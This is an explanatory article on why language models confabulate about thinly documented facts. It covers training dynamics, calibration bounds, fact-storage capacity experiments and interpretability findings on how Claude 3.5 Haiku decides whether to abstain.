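# Partial knowledge and confabulation in language models: why models guess about thinly documented facts

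## What a language model stores, and three kinds of factual question

A large language model is a computer program that continues a passage of text by assigning a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next, picking one, adding it to the passage and repeating the process. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude work this way, and people use them like reference books, to look up when a scientist was born or how old a town is. Many of the answers are right, but some are fluent, specific and false. A false or unsupported statement presented as fact is usually called a hallucination. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the inner workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from the AI company Anthropic, and reported that hallucination is especially common with relatively obscure facts.

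A model's parametric knowledge is what it can recall without a web search or a supplied document. The name comes from the model's parameters, or weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. This knowledge can be partial. For example, a model may have learned that a village exists and which river it stands on, but not the year it was founded.

### How facts get into the weights

Developers train a model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they run a huge body of text through the network. At each position the network outputs its probabilities for the next token, and the training procedure shifts the weights a little so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. The quantity that this procedure pushes down is the cross-entropy loss,

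L = E[−log p̂(x)],

where x is a piece of text from the training corpus and p̂(x) is the probability that the model gives it. A token that had a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the loss, and a token that had 0.01 adds about 4.6. Truth does not appear in the formula. As OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* puts it for a general audience, the training text carries no true/false labels, only examples of fluent language.

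A language model learns facts as a by-product of learning to predict text. The training text states in many wordings that Peter the Great founded Saint Petersburg in 1703, and a network whose weights link the city to that year predicts all those sentences more accurately. When a fact follows no pattern and is not repeated, training has little to work with. OpenAI compares the task to labelling photographs of pets with each pet's birthday, which no algorithm could learn to do from the pictures. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes the resulting errors to fitting a model to the distribution of text at all, rather than to writing word by word, though a particular architecture can add more errors.

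A base model, which has been pretrained but not trained further, guesses freely. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku an unfinished sentence about the sport Michael Batkin plays, without any chat formatting. The model completed it with pickleball and added a short description of the game. It had no information about Batkin, but in ordinary text a sentence that starts this way nearly always goes on to name a sport.

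In post-training, the second stage, developers train the base model further on sample conversations and on ratings of its answers until it behaves like an assistant. They often also aim to reduce hallucination. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku the Batkin question as a chat assistant, the output was an apology for having no definitive record of a sports figure by that name. This is abstention, which means declining to give a requested fact for lack of knowledge. Researchers often call this refusal, a word they also use for a different behaviour, turning down harmful requests. In this account, post-training adds abstention to a model that already guesses.

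A language model has to be trained to abstain because its weights have no index. A conventional database keeps founding years in a table, and a query for a village that isn't in the table returns an empty result, which the program can report. Kalai and colleagues point out that it is easy to build a system that never hallucinates by combining a question-and-answer database with a calculator. The system answers a fixed set of questions (the chemical symbol for gold, 3+8) and prints "I don't know" for everything else. In a language model, the same weights carry facts, grammar and style, and every prompt yields a set of probabilities that add up to one, whether or not the corpus contained the answer. No output corresponds to the database's empty result. "I don't know" is another string of tokens, so the model has to assign it a higher probability than a guess such as "1768".

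The model still has some trace of what is missing. *Do I Know This Entity?* found patterns in models' internal activity that indicate whether a model recognises a person or a film, and showed that manipulating these patterns could make the model abstain or hallucinate. But such a learned pattern is an estimate, so it can be wrong in a way that a table lookup cannot.

### Three founding years

The entity is the thing a question is about, such as a person, place or paper. The attribute is the particular fact that would answer the question, such as a birthday, author or founding year. Coverage is how much information the training text contains about either.

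Consider one attribute, the founding year, for three entities. The example is an illustration, not a test result.

The first entity is Quellmarsh, a village that does not exist. A question about its founding year rests on a fabricated premise, because it assumes that an invented village is real. The second is a real village with a few lines of documentation. Suppose a gazetteer and a walking guide both give its district and river, and a single page of local history gives its founding year as 1742. The third is Saint Petersburg.

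The corpus has no coverage of Quellmarsh and an enormous amount of Saint Petersburg. The real village is thinly documented, meaning that it exists but the corpus contains little about it. Its coverage is also uneven, since two sources mention the river and only one gives the year. Kalai and colleagues draw the same contrast with birthdays. Einstein's appears many times, while another person's may appear once, in an obituary. Outsiders can seldom search a model's training text, so researchers usually estimate coverage from page views or from counts in other text collections. They have no common threshold for "thin". In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, a study of Polish language models, Brzezinka (2026) used lower-league athletes, minor authors and small villages as the thinly documented subjects.

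According to a common account of hallucination, a familiar name switches off a model's trained habit of abstaining, and a few lines of text may be enough to make a name familiar but not enough for the model to learn a date. The model would therefore abstain on Quellmarsh, because the name is unfamiliar, and answer 1703 for Saint Petersburg. For the real village, it would give a wrong year, say 1768, in the same assured tone.

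The best-known support for this account comes from two prompts that Lindsey and colleagues tried. They asked Haiku to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a prominent deep-learning researcher, and it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. They then asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher on their own team, and Haiku declined to name one.

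The Karpathy and Batson examples fit the account, but they do not correspond exactly to the three villages. Batson is as real as Karpathy and has written papers, yet the model treated his name much like that of the unknown Michael Batkin, so being real is not enough to produce a guess. The error involved Karpathy, who is well known. His name was familiar enough to trigger an answer, but the model could not supply the attribute. The model might therefore treat a village with very thin coverage as it treats Quellmarsh, and it might guess about a minor detail of a well-documented city's history.

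The evidence only partly supports the hypothesis that models abstain on invented subjects and guess on obscure ones. Lindsey and colleagues present their cases as existence proofs from one model, selected because the method worked on them. Other models rarely abstain even on invented subjects. Brzezinka counted two refusals in 2,520 answers about athletes, a third of whom did not exist.

### Why the middle error is hard to catch

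A wrong year for the real village, however often it occurs, does more harm to a reader than a wrong year for either of the others. If a model dates Quellmarsh to 1768, a reader can find out with one search that there is no such place and reject the whole answer. If it misdates Saint Petersburg, many readers will notice, and the rest can find the right year in any encyclopedia. But a search for the real village will confirm that it exists. The answer probably names the right district and river too, and a reader who confirms those details has more reason to trust the year, which is the one part that needed checking. The year also has the right form and falls in a believable century. The reader could find the error only by checking the page of local history that gives the year, which someone who had to ask the model would not have.

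For example, Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots, GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different title, year and university. All three titles were believable for a computer scientist, but none of the titles or years was correct. Anyone comparing the answers could see that at least two of them had to be wrong. But most people ask only one chatbot, once, and any of the three answers would have looked plausible alone.

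The wording doesn't help either. The definition in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) centres on the fact that a confidently stated error gives the reader no cue to check it, whereas "I'm not sure, but perhaps 1768" does. The paper counts a response as confident if it does not explicitly express uncertainty, and most chatbot answers to short factual questions fit that description.

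### Confidence and calibration

A language model assigns probabilities to possible answers. For a thinly documented founding date, it might give 1768 a probability of 4 per cent and 1742 a probability of 3 per cent, and spread the rest over other years. For the founding of Saint Petersburg, it might give 1703 a probability of 99 per cent. The reader sees both dates stated in the same way, without the probabilities.

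Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. A model is calibrated if, for every level of confidence c,

P(correct | confidence c) = c,

so that of all the answers to which it gives a confidence of 70 per cent, 70 per cent are right. Kalai and colleagues borrow an analogy from the statistician A. P. Dawid, who applied the idea to weather forecasters: on the days with a forecast of a 30 per cent chance of rain, it should rain about 30 per cent of the time.

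A calibrated model can still be ignorant. If it has no information about someone's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 days, it is perfectly calibrated, but any date it gives has a 364 in 365 chance of being wrong. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, as his birthday is in autumn. The different answers suggest that the model spread its probability over many dates, but no single reply showed this. For a model to abstain when its confidence is low, it needs a way to measure that confidence and apply a cut-off, in addition to being calibrated.

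Confidence can also mean either the probability that a model assigns to its answer or the figure it writes when a user asks how sure it is, and the two may differ. Base models are often well calibrated in the first sense. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, indicate that post-training can worsen this calibration.

### Where "confabulation" comes from

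Many researchers prefer to call the invented founding year a confabulation, meaning a hallucination that fills a gap in knowledge with plausible invented detail. The word comes from clinical psychology and psychiatry. The Russian psychiatrist Sergei Korsakoff described the symptom in 1889 in patients with amnesia. According to StatPearls, a medical reference work, it is nicknamed "honest lying" because patients believe the false memories they produce and don't intend to deceive.

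In 1901 Karl Bonhoeffer separated confabulations of embarrassment, which cover an exposed gap in memory, from spontaneous ones, which go well beyond the gap and are often fantastic. Later writers renamed the first kind "provoked" because it comes in response to a question. StatPearls gives the example of a patient who is asked who the forty-fourth president of the United States was and gives a wrong name instead of saying "I don't know". Healthy people also confabulate in this way when a memory has faded.

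Like chatbots, people who confabulate mix true statements with false ones. *Stranger than Fiction*, a paper on everyday confabulation, describes Henry, a man with frontal brain damage, who correctly reports that he is married with four children but adds that he married four months ago, when he has been married for 30 years. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* (Dalla Barba and La Corte, 2015) reviews research in which bizarre or implausible stories made up less than 5 per cent of confabulations. Anyone who did not know the patient's life could not tell the rest from true memories.

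The analogy is weaker as an explanation, because the word "confabulation" describes how the answers look but not how a network produces them. Clinicians also dispute that patients confabulate to fill gaps. Psychiatric Times' *Confabulation*, a clinical review, notes that the severity of amnesia does not correlate with the tendency to confabulate, and that some patients confabulate with no memory deficit. The symptom also affects memories of one's own life more than general knowledge, whereas a question about a village calls for general knowledge.

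Technical papers also use "confabulation" loosely. *Confabulation* (2024), a paper on language models, gives one reason to prefer the term to "hallucination", which is that it doesn't suggest a program has sensory experiences, but notes that researchers commonly treat the two as synonyms. Kim and colleagues use it more narrowly, for confident errors that persist however the question is reworded. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) applies it to people who were given questions they could not answer and invented answers for the researchers to collect.

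The meaning of "hallucination" is hardly more settled. Some researchers use it for any conflict with the facts, others for a conflict with a supplied document or with the training text. Kim and colleagues audited papers with the word in their titles from five major conferences and found that only 35 per cent defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only 4 had done so in their own work. The definition affects the measured hallucination rate. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about villages, gets 60 right, gets 25 wrong while warning that it is unsure, and gets 15 wrong without a warning. Its hallucination rate is 40 per cent if every error counts, but 15 per cent if only the errors without a warning count.

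## What training leaves behind when a fact is rare

The more often a model's training text states a fact, the more likely the model is to answer a question about it correctly. Two studies from 2023 found this for trivia questions. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal and colleagues counted the pretraining documents that mention both the entity in a question and its answer, and found that accuracy rose with the count. To check that well-known subjects weren't just easier for some other reason, they retrained a model without some of these documents, and its accuracy fell on the questions that depended on them. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues measured coverage by Wikipedia page views and built PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions about entities ranging from famous to obscure. Larger models did better than smaller ones on popular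 entities but hardly any better on obscure ones.

Both studies tested models several generations old, so their accuracy figures no longer describe what current chatbots can recall. An accuracy score is also a poor measure of how much a model has learned about an entity whose details it gets wrong. To find that out, researchers have trained small models on text whose every sentence they control.

### The kind of answer comes before the answer

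In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on biographies of invented people. Each person had a unique name and six attributes: date of birth, birthplace, university, subject of study, employer and place of residence. To write a biography, a program picked a person, put each attribute into one of several sentence templates and shuffled the sentences. The program chose each person's attributes at random, so a model could not work out one from another and had to store them to get them right.

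The researchers looked only at the loss on the words that state an attribute, such as "Shanghai" in a sentence about a birthplace. They kept back some templates for testing, so that a model could not score well by reciting a sentence from its training text. They also calculated the lowest loss that a model could reach if it had learned how common each value was but nothing about any individual. This no-knowledge baseline is the entropy of the attribute,

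H = −Σ q(v) log q(v),

where q(v) is the share of people who have the value v. With 200 equally common birthplaces, H is log 200, or about 5.3. A model at this baseline completes a sentence about a birthplace with the name of a city, but it gives the same probabilities for everyone.

Training went through three phases. In the first, which was very short, the model learned the overall distribution of values and its loss reached the baseline. In the second phase, the loss stayed there for a long time. The model began to connect individuals with their own attributes only in the third phase, when the loss fell below the baseline. The length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the dataset. The researchers saw the same sequence when they changed the learning rate, the model size and the type of network.

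Every biography in the dataset helps teach a model that a birthplace is a city and that some cities are more likely than others, but only James Frida Zhu's biographies can teach it that he comes from Shanghai. The same difference probably explains how a model can learn a name and its general type from a few mentions without learning the details. A sentence about a thinly documented village resembles sentences about thousands of other villages, so the model needs very little text to learn that the name belongs to a village. It has also already learned what sort of year belongs in a sentence about a founding, but it can learn this village's founding year only from text about this village. This is an inference from the experiment, in which every name belonged to a person and the model had no types of entity to tell apart.

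The plateau lasts because the network has to develop a way to look facts up. Zucchet and colleagues draw on earlier research to describe recall in three steps. First, an early attention layer, which moves information between positions in the text, gathers the parts of a name together. Feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, then retrieve the attributes associated with that name. Finally, a late attention layer selects the attribute that the sentence calls for. Until that last step works, the correction from a wrong birthplace spreads over irrelevant words and hardly reaches the name.

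To test this explanation, Zucchet and colleagues saved one model's attention patterns at various points in training and imposed them on new models trained from scratch. New models given patterns from after the plateau learned without a plateau. Patterns from the first phase made learning slower than untrained patterns did, apparently because they directed attention to the words that signal the type of attribute and away from the name. The researchers also report that the final model does not retain the data it was trained on before the plateau ended.

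In real text, some people appear far more often than others. When the researchers made their dataset moderately uneven, the plateau became shorter, because a lookup mechanism that develops on frequent names also works for other names. But the speed of learning after the plateau depended mainly on the least frequent people. Famous subjects therefore help a model learn how to recall facts, but they don't give it any more text about a person who has only two biographies.

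Zucchet and colleagues also tested the models on names that were absent from the training text. The best possible prediction for an unseen name is the overall distribution, which spreads probability over all the cities. The models departed from it as soon as they began to learn about individuals, and put too much probability on particular wrong values. They were less confident about unseen names than about people in the training data, but still overconfident. A mechanism that returns an attribute for a name will return something for any name, and these models were not trained to abstain. They were also very small, with 44 million parameters excluding word embeddings. An unseen name has no biography, like the invented Quellmarsh, so the result does not directly measure overconfidence about a real village with a little coverage.

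Adding rare facts after training can make a model lose facts it already knew. When the researchers trained a finished model on new individuals, its performance on the old ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing old biographies into the new data restored only part of the lost performance.

### How many mentions a fact needs

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used similar biographies to measure how many bits of knowledge a network can hold. An attribute with D equally likely values takes log₂ D bits, so a choice between two takes one bit. In their dataset, a date of birth is one of 67,200 possibilities and takes about 16 bits, while a university is one of 300 and takes about 8. Together, a person's attributes take 47.6 bits, not counting the name. By the same arithmetic, details take more bits to store than types,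 even before accounting for their rarity. A model needs one bit to record whether a place is a village or a town, if the two are equally common, but about ten bits to record a founding year out of a thousand equally likely ones.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained models of between 1 million and 500 million parameters on facts about 10,000 to 10 million people, and calculated from the loss how many bits each model must have stored. When the training text stated every fact 1,000 times, the models stored up to about 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. When it stated each fact 100 times, the peak fell to about 1 bit per parameter. They call each statement of a fact an exposure, whatever its wording. They suggest that a single pass through Wikipedia might expose a model to the capital of the United States 1,000 times, and a pass through Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages, a million times.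 Their "rare" facts, with 100 exposures, are therefore much better documented than a founding year that appears on one page of local history.

It is less clear whether large models run out of room, because the answer depends heavily on which facts they are meant to store. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which by Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate is more than the knowledge in the English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), a paper on estimating the size of undisclosed models from the facts they hold, cites a later figure of about 3.6 bits per parameter by Morris and colleagues. It also cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would take 100 passes over the data and about 1,000 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as the 7-billion-parameter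 model has.

The figure of 2 bits also comes from text that contained only useful facts. Allen-Zhu and Li then added seven tokens of junk for every useful one. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, the model's capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20. With 300 exposures it fell by a factor of 3, and with 1,000 by a factor of 1.3. Junk text therefore harms rare facts much more than common ones. Adding a marker at the start of each useful passage, comparable to the domain name of a reliable website, reduced the twentyfold loss to a twofold one. The model learned without instruction which marker went with useful text. A local history page on a little-known website would have no such advantage.

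Repeating a fact in identical words does not help much either. In its basic setting, an earlier paper in the same series, *Physics of Language Models* (2023), used one biography for each of 100,000 people, with the sentences always in the same order. According to Allen-Zhu and Li, a model trained on such uniform text can memorise it word for word and still answer almost no questions about it. A model might therefore continue the local history page from its opening words but fail to produce 1742 when asked when the village was founded. Copies of the page on other websites would only add exposures to the same wording.

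### How much the training text leaves out

A separate, statistical argument concerns facts that the training text never states, rather than the rarely stated facts in these experiments. It starts with a way to estimate how much a sample has missed, which Alan Turing found and the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. The estimate is the share of the sample made up of items that occur exactly once.

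Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays. Of these, 800 concern 50 famous people, with 16 statements each, and the other 200 concern 200 people, with one statement each. The missing mass is the probability that the next birthday statement from the same source concerns someone who is not yet in the corpus. We can estimate it by removing one statement and treating it as the new one. The person it concerns is absent from the rest of the corpus only if they appeared once. This is true for 200 of the 1,000 statements, so the missing mass is about 20 per cent.

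Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, turned this estimate into a lower limit on hallucination. They considered a model that is trained on error-free text and generates statements without a prompt. The statements concern arbitrary facts, which no rule connects to other facts. One example is a sentence about a woman who ate a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday because the restaurant had good reviews.

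A model could avoid all errors by repeating only statements from its corpus. In the birthday example, those statements would then make up all of its output but only about 80 per cent of new text from the same source, so the model would be giving them too much probability. Kalai and Vempala call a model calibrated if the statements to which it gives a certain probability occur about that often in natural text. To be calibrated, the model has to move about 20 per cent of its output to statements that were not in the corpus. It has no basis for telling which of these are true, so if false ones far outnumber true ones, nearly all of that 20 per cent will be false.

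Their simplest bound holds with a probability of at least 99 per cent over possible training sets:

hallucination rate ≥ (facts that occur once)/n − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts)/(number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√n,

where n is the number of training documents. For sentences about lunch the third term is negligible, because every true sentence has an enormous number of false variants. For birthdays it is not. Each person has 364 wrong dates for one right date, and 300/364 is 0.82, which more than cancels a missing mass of 0.2. The 2024 bound therefore shows nothing about the birthday example.

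The bound also depends on how often facts of a given kind appear only once. Kalai and Vempala point out that most articles and books appear in many places, since their authors want people to find them. Statistics alone therefore would not make a model invent titles, and they suggest limited capacity as another possible cause.

### From judging statements to generating them

Kalai and colleagues extended the argument in 2025 by comparing generating statements with a seemingly easier task they call Is-It-Valid, in which a classifier labels a statement as valid or as an error. Half of the test statements are valid statements drawn from the training distribution, and the other half are errors drawn at random from the set E of all plausible errors.

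Any language model can serve as such a classifier. One labels a statement valid if the model gives it a probability greater than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and labels it an error otherwise. If V is the set of valid statements, the rate at which the model generates errors satisfies

generative error ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ.

The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration at a single threshold. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above that threshold and the share of natural text those statements make up.

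The factor of 2 comes from the two ways the classifier can fail. One is to accept a false statement. Half of the test is spread evenly over the |E| errors, so this statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test. The model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice its share of the test.

The classifier may also reject valid statements. If the valid statements it rejects make up a share b of natural text, they make up b/2 of the test. The model must then give the statements below the threshold a total probability of b, up to the difference δ. Each valid statement among them has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the valid ones together have at most |V|/|E|. The rest of b must fall on false statements. The generated errors are again about twice the misclassifications, and adding the two cases gives the inequality.

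A version of the theorem for questions and answers covers birthdays. A classifier can store the right date for people in the corpus, but it has no information about anyone else's birthday and will be wrong about those half the time on average. If 20 per cent of the questions concern people outside the corpus, the misclassification rate is about 10 per cent, and doubling it gives a generative error of about 20 per cent.

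Nobody can count the people outside the corpus, so Kalai and colleagues estimate their share with the singleton rate,

sr = (questions that the training data answer exactly once)/N,

where N is the number of training examples. With a probability of at least 99 per cent,

generative error ≥ sr − 2/(number of wrong answers) − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

For a singleton rate of 20 per cent and 364 wrong dates, the second term is 0.55 percentage points. With a billion training examples, the third term is about 0.5 points, so a perfectly calibrated model must get at least 18.9 per cent of the answers wrong. With a million examples, the third term rises to 11.8 points and the minimum error rate falls to 7.7 per cent. This minimum could not be much higher when the number of training examples is large, because Kalai and colleagues also construct a calibrated model whose error rate is then almost exactly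 20 per cent.

The 20 per cent singleton rate is a share of statements, 200 out of 1,000. In the corpus described above, the people who appear only once make up 80 per cent of the people, 200 out of 250. The error rate is likewise an average over questions weighted by how often the corpus mentions each person, so Einstein counts many times. Someone who asked only about people outside the corpus would almost always get a wrong date.

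The result also assumes that the training statements are all true and that each fact has only one wording. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when these assumptions fail. But when the assumption that every date is equally likely fails, a model can make fewer errors. For example, if people called Noel tend to have birthdays in December, a model can use the name to do somewhat better than chance.

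The calculation concerns facts that the corpus omits, though it is easy to misread as a claim that models get wrong the facts that appear once. The calibrated model that Kalai and colleagues construct reproduces every birthday in the corpus, including those that appear once, and errs only on people whom the corpus omits. The theorem uses singletons because their number indicates how many other facts are missing. It therefore gives no reason to expect a wrong year for the village in the local history page. The exposure experiments do, because a model is unlikely to be able to retrieve a year that its training text states once, in one wording, surrounded by unrelated text. A real base model will make both kinds of error, and the singleton rate accounts only for errors about omitted facts.

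### How abstention escapes the bound

Suppose a model gives the right date for everyone in the corpus and says "I don't know" for everyone else, while the training text always gives a date. The model makes no errors. But "I don't know" makes up 20 per cent of its answers and never appears as an answer in the training text, so δ is 0.2. Subtracting δ from the singleton rate leaves zero, so the theorem holds without requiring any hallucinations.

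Pretraining works against this solution. If a model gives too much total probability to the statements above the threshold, scaling all their probabilities down by the same factor will reduce the cross-entropy loss. A large network can easily learn this adjustment, so pretraining tends to bring δ close to zero. That is why Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Post-training has other objectives and can make abstention more likely, although many of the tests that developers use give no credit for it.

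The theorem in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* allows a model to be both accurate and honest about its confidence, although the title can suggest otherwise. A model that abstains on birthdays it has not learned is miscalibrated only in the sense that its output differs from the text it imitates, where writers who mention a birthday usually give the date. Its confidence in the answers it does give can still match how often they are right. Kalai and Vempala warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable.

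### Is hallucination built into the architecture?

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue in *Incentives or Ontology?* that hallucination is built into the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current chatbots, and that better incentives could not cure it. In their view, a transformer fills gaps in its training data with whatever fits the pattern, because nothing inside it corresponds to ignorance. A missing fact is only a weak statistical signal, and the model produces "I don't know" only when a prompt resembles earlier prompts that had this answer.

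Their evidence comes from a program they call a Licensing Oracle. It compares each answer a model proposes with a structured database and makes the model abstain if the database does not support the answer. They tested it on questions about rivers in the United States and about philosophers. All the answers that passed the check were correct.

Kalai and colleagues, like Ackermann and Emanuilov, expect base models to invent facts where the training data are thin. The two papers disagree about whether a transformer contains anything on which it could base an abstention. *Do I Know This Entity?* is evidence that it does, because changing the internal patterns that mark a name as familiar changed whether the models abstained. Zucchet and colleagues also found that models were less confident about names outside their training data, even if they had never learned to abstain. Ackermann and Emanuilov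 could rightly reply that these are statistical signals and not knowledge of the facts, but a signal can still help a model decide when to abstain if it differs between known and unknown cases.

The Licensing Oracle is a filter that passes only answers a database confirms. If the database is correct, those answers will be correct, whatever system proposes them. The experiment therefore shows that checking works, but not that training a model to abstain would fail. The filter is also limited by what its database contains. If the village is missing, the filter will block the correct year, 1742, along with the wrong one. Ackermann and Emanuilov have a good case that a model cannot guarantee its own accuracy without an outside check, but their stronger claim, that incentives cannot address the cause of hallucination, does not follow from it.

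Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, used Kalai and Vempala's mathematical framework to look for the weakest condition that forces a model to hallucinate. They conclude that it is innovation, the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. If the training data are all true, a false statement must be new, so hallucination requires innovation.

To show the reverse, they assume that at most K statements are true and that all |U| unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Each unseen statement then has a probability of at most K/|U| of being true. If K is tiny compared with |U|, a model that gives any probability to unseen statements will almost certainly hallucinate, and nearly all of that probability is likely to be on false statements. Calibration plays no part in this argument, so even a miscalibrated model has to stop making new statements to avoid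 hallucinating.

Das and Srivastava also close a gap in the earlier work. Under the same assumptions, one of Kalai and Vempala's bounds becomes useless once the corpus is large enough, which left open the possibility that more data could eliminate hallucination. The new bounds do not depend on corpus size. But when Das and Srivastava express the limit in terms of missing mass, they have to divide the missing mass by K + 1. With a million true statements and a missing mass of 20 per cent, the guaranteed hallucination rate is at most 0.00002 per cent. This version of the limit shows that some hallucination must occur but gives no useful estimate of how much.

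Das and Srivastava trained n-gram models, which predict each word from the few words before it, on 2,350 customer reviews and then had them generate reviews. The share of generated texts that were new rose and fell with the share that judges rejected. The judges, who were the researchers themselves and four language models, decided whether each text could be a review. A well-written complaint about a meal that nobody ate would pass, so the experiment measured whether the texts made sense but not whether they were true.

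The assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true is the weakest part of the argument. Das and Srivastava suggest that statements could be strings of words. A new wording of "Saint Petersburg was founded in 1703" would then count as innovation, as would a correct comparison between the ages of two cities. Both are much more likely to be true than a random unseen sentence. Kalai and Vempala limited their claim to arbitrary facts, for which the assumption is reasonable. If a model's training text never gave a village's founding year, the model has little basis for assigning 1742 a higher probability than 1768. It can avoid innovation in this case by answering "I don't know", as long as those words occur in its training data, but it needs some way to detect that the year is missing.

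## How a model decides whether to answer

To abstain when it doesn't know the village's founding year, a chat model needs some internal quantity that differs between facts stored in its weights and facts that aren't. Several models have a recognition signal, internal activity that marks an entity as familiar or unfamiliar. But a signal that the village is familiar doesn't show whether the model knows its founding year.

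Two tools make the signal visible. When a model reads a prompt, each layer of the network represents each token as a list of a few thousand numbers, its activations. Single entries in the list are hard to interpret, because networks seem to represent more concepts than they have neurons and so use the same neurons for several concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rewrite the activations x as a sum,

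x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + … + b,

where each d is a fixed direction from a large dictionary, each a is the strength of that direction, and b is a constant. Training penalises both the error in the reconstruction and the number of strengths above zero, so any one token uses only a few directions. Many of these directions, or features, match something a person can name, such as a city or a sport. To test what a feature does, researchers steer the model: they add a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations and see whether the output changes.

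An attribution graph maps how features influence one another on a single prompt. Lindsey and colleagues drew such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku by building a stand-in for the model, with 30 million features in place of its feed-forward neurons. The stand-in kept Haiku's attention patterns and included correction terms for the remaining differences between the two. They traced how features strengthened or weakened one another on the way to a particular output token, dropped the weak links and grouped similar features by hand. Because a graph describes the stand-in, it only suggests how Haiku works, so they tested its predictions by boosting or suppressing features in Haiku itself. The method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

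### Abstention by default

Lindsey and colleagues traced Haiku's response to the question about Michael Batkin's sport back from the first token of its apology. They found two competing pathways. Features related to sport raised the probability of naming one, but a group of "can't answer" features pushed towards an apology and outweighed them. The "can't answer" features are active when the assistant in a conversation disputes the premise of a question or reports that it has too little information.

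Part of their input came from features that respond to any text formatted as a conversation between a person and an assistant. Haiku therefore seems to begin every chat reply with a bias towards abstaining. "Unfamiliar name" features added to this bias. The tokens of Batkin's name and a general feature for first names both activated them, which suggests that the network treats any name as unfamiliar until something else in it overrides that default.

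By default, the network tends to abstain, and stored information about a name makes it more likely to answer. This lets it work without an index, because it never has to detect that a search has failed.

The researchers then asked the same question about the basketball player Michael Jordan, and Haiku answered correctly. Features specific to Jordan activated "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppressed the "can't answer" features, leaving them inactive or weaker than on the Batkin prompt.

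If that explanation is right, boosting the suppressing features should make Haiku guess about someone it doesn't know. When the researchers boosted them on the Batkin prompt, Haiku named an apparently random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed the "known answer" features on the Jordan prompt, Haiku sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

The two prompts can't distinguish knowledge of a person from knowledge of the requested fact. Haiku had both for Jordan and neither for Batkin, so it would have given the same two replies whether the signal tracked only the name or the sport.

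### A familiar name without the answer

The questions about academic papers come closer to separating the two. When Haiku declined to answer about Josh Batson's papers, the graph looked much like the one for Batkin. The assistant features and two features for unknown names activated the "can't answer" group, and none of the "known answer" features from the Jordan prompt was active. When the researchers boosted the "known answer" features, the unknown-name and "can't answer" features weakened and Haiku hallucinated. Stronger boosts had a larger effect.

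On the Andrej Karpathy prompt, several of the "known entity" and "known answer" features were active without any intervention. They were weaker than on the Jordan prompt but still partly suppressed the "can't answer" features, and Haiku named a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. When the researchers heavily suppressed the familiarity features, the "unfamiliar name" and "can't answer" features strengthened, and Haiku eventually abstained. Recognition of Karpathy's name was therefore part of what had kept Haiku from abstaining.

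Lindsey and colleagues infer that Haiku recognised Karpathy without knowing any of his papers. The wrong title it gave is limited evidence for this, because the model may have stored a real Karpathy title but produced a more famous one instead. In either case, the familiarity features were active when Haiku gave the wrong answer.

Much simplified, and in notation that is not the paper's, the four prompts fit one comparison. Haiku abstains if

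D + U(e) − K(e) > S(e, r),

where e is the entity and r the attribute that the question asks for. D is the default push towards abstaining, U the extra push from an unfamiliar name, and K the suppression from a familiar one. S is the push towards an answer of the requested kind. For Batkin and Batson, U is high and K is close to zero. For Jordan, K is large. For Karpathy, K is smaller but still large enough.

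The attribute r appears only on the right, so the left side is the same whether or not the weights store that attribute. S can be high without a stored answer, because a model that has learned what a sport or a paper title looks like can always propose one. Several of the "known answer" features were also active for Karpathy, although their name suggests that they check the answer.

The model would guess about the thinly documented village only if every mention of the village strengthened K, regardless of its content. Four prompts cannot confirm this, and K might have no effect without far more text than a gazetteer entry.

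Brzezinka's study of the Polish Bielik models measured the gap between recognition and knowledge on many more names. It used two measures of how concentrated a model's activity is across its neurons before it begins to answer. The better measure separated famous from invented athletes, cities, writers and musicians with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00 in models of every size. AUROC is the probability that the measure correctly ranks a random famous name against a random invented one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

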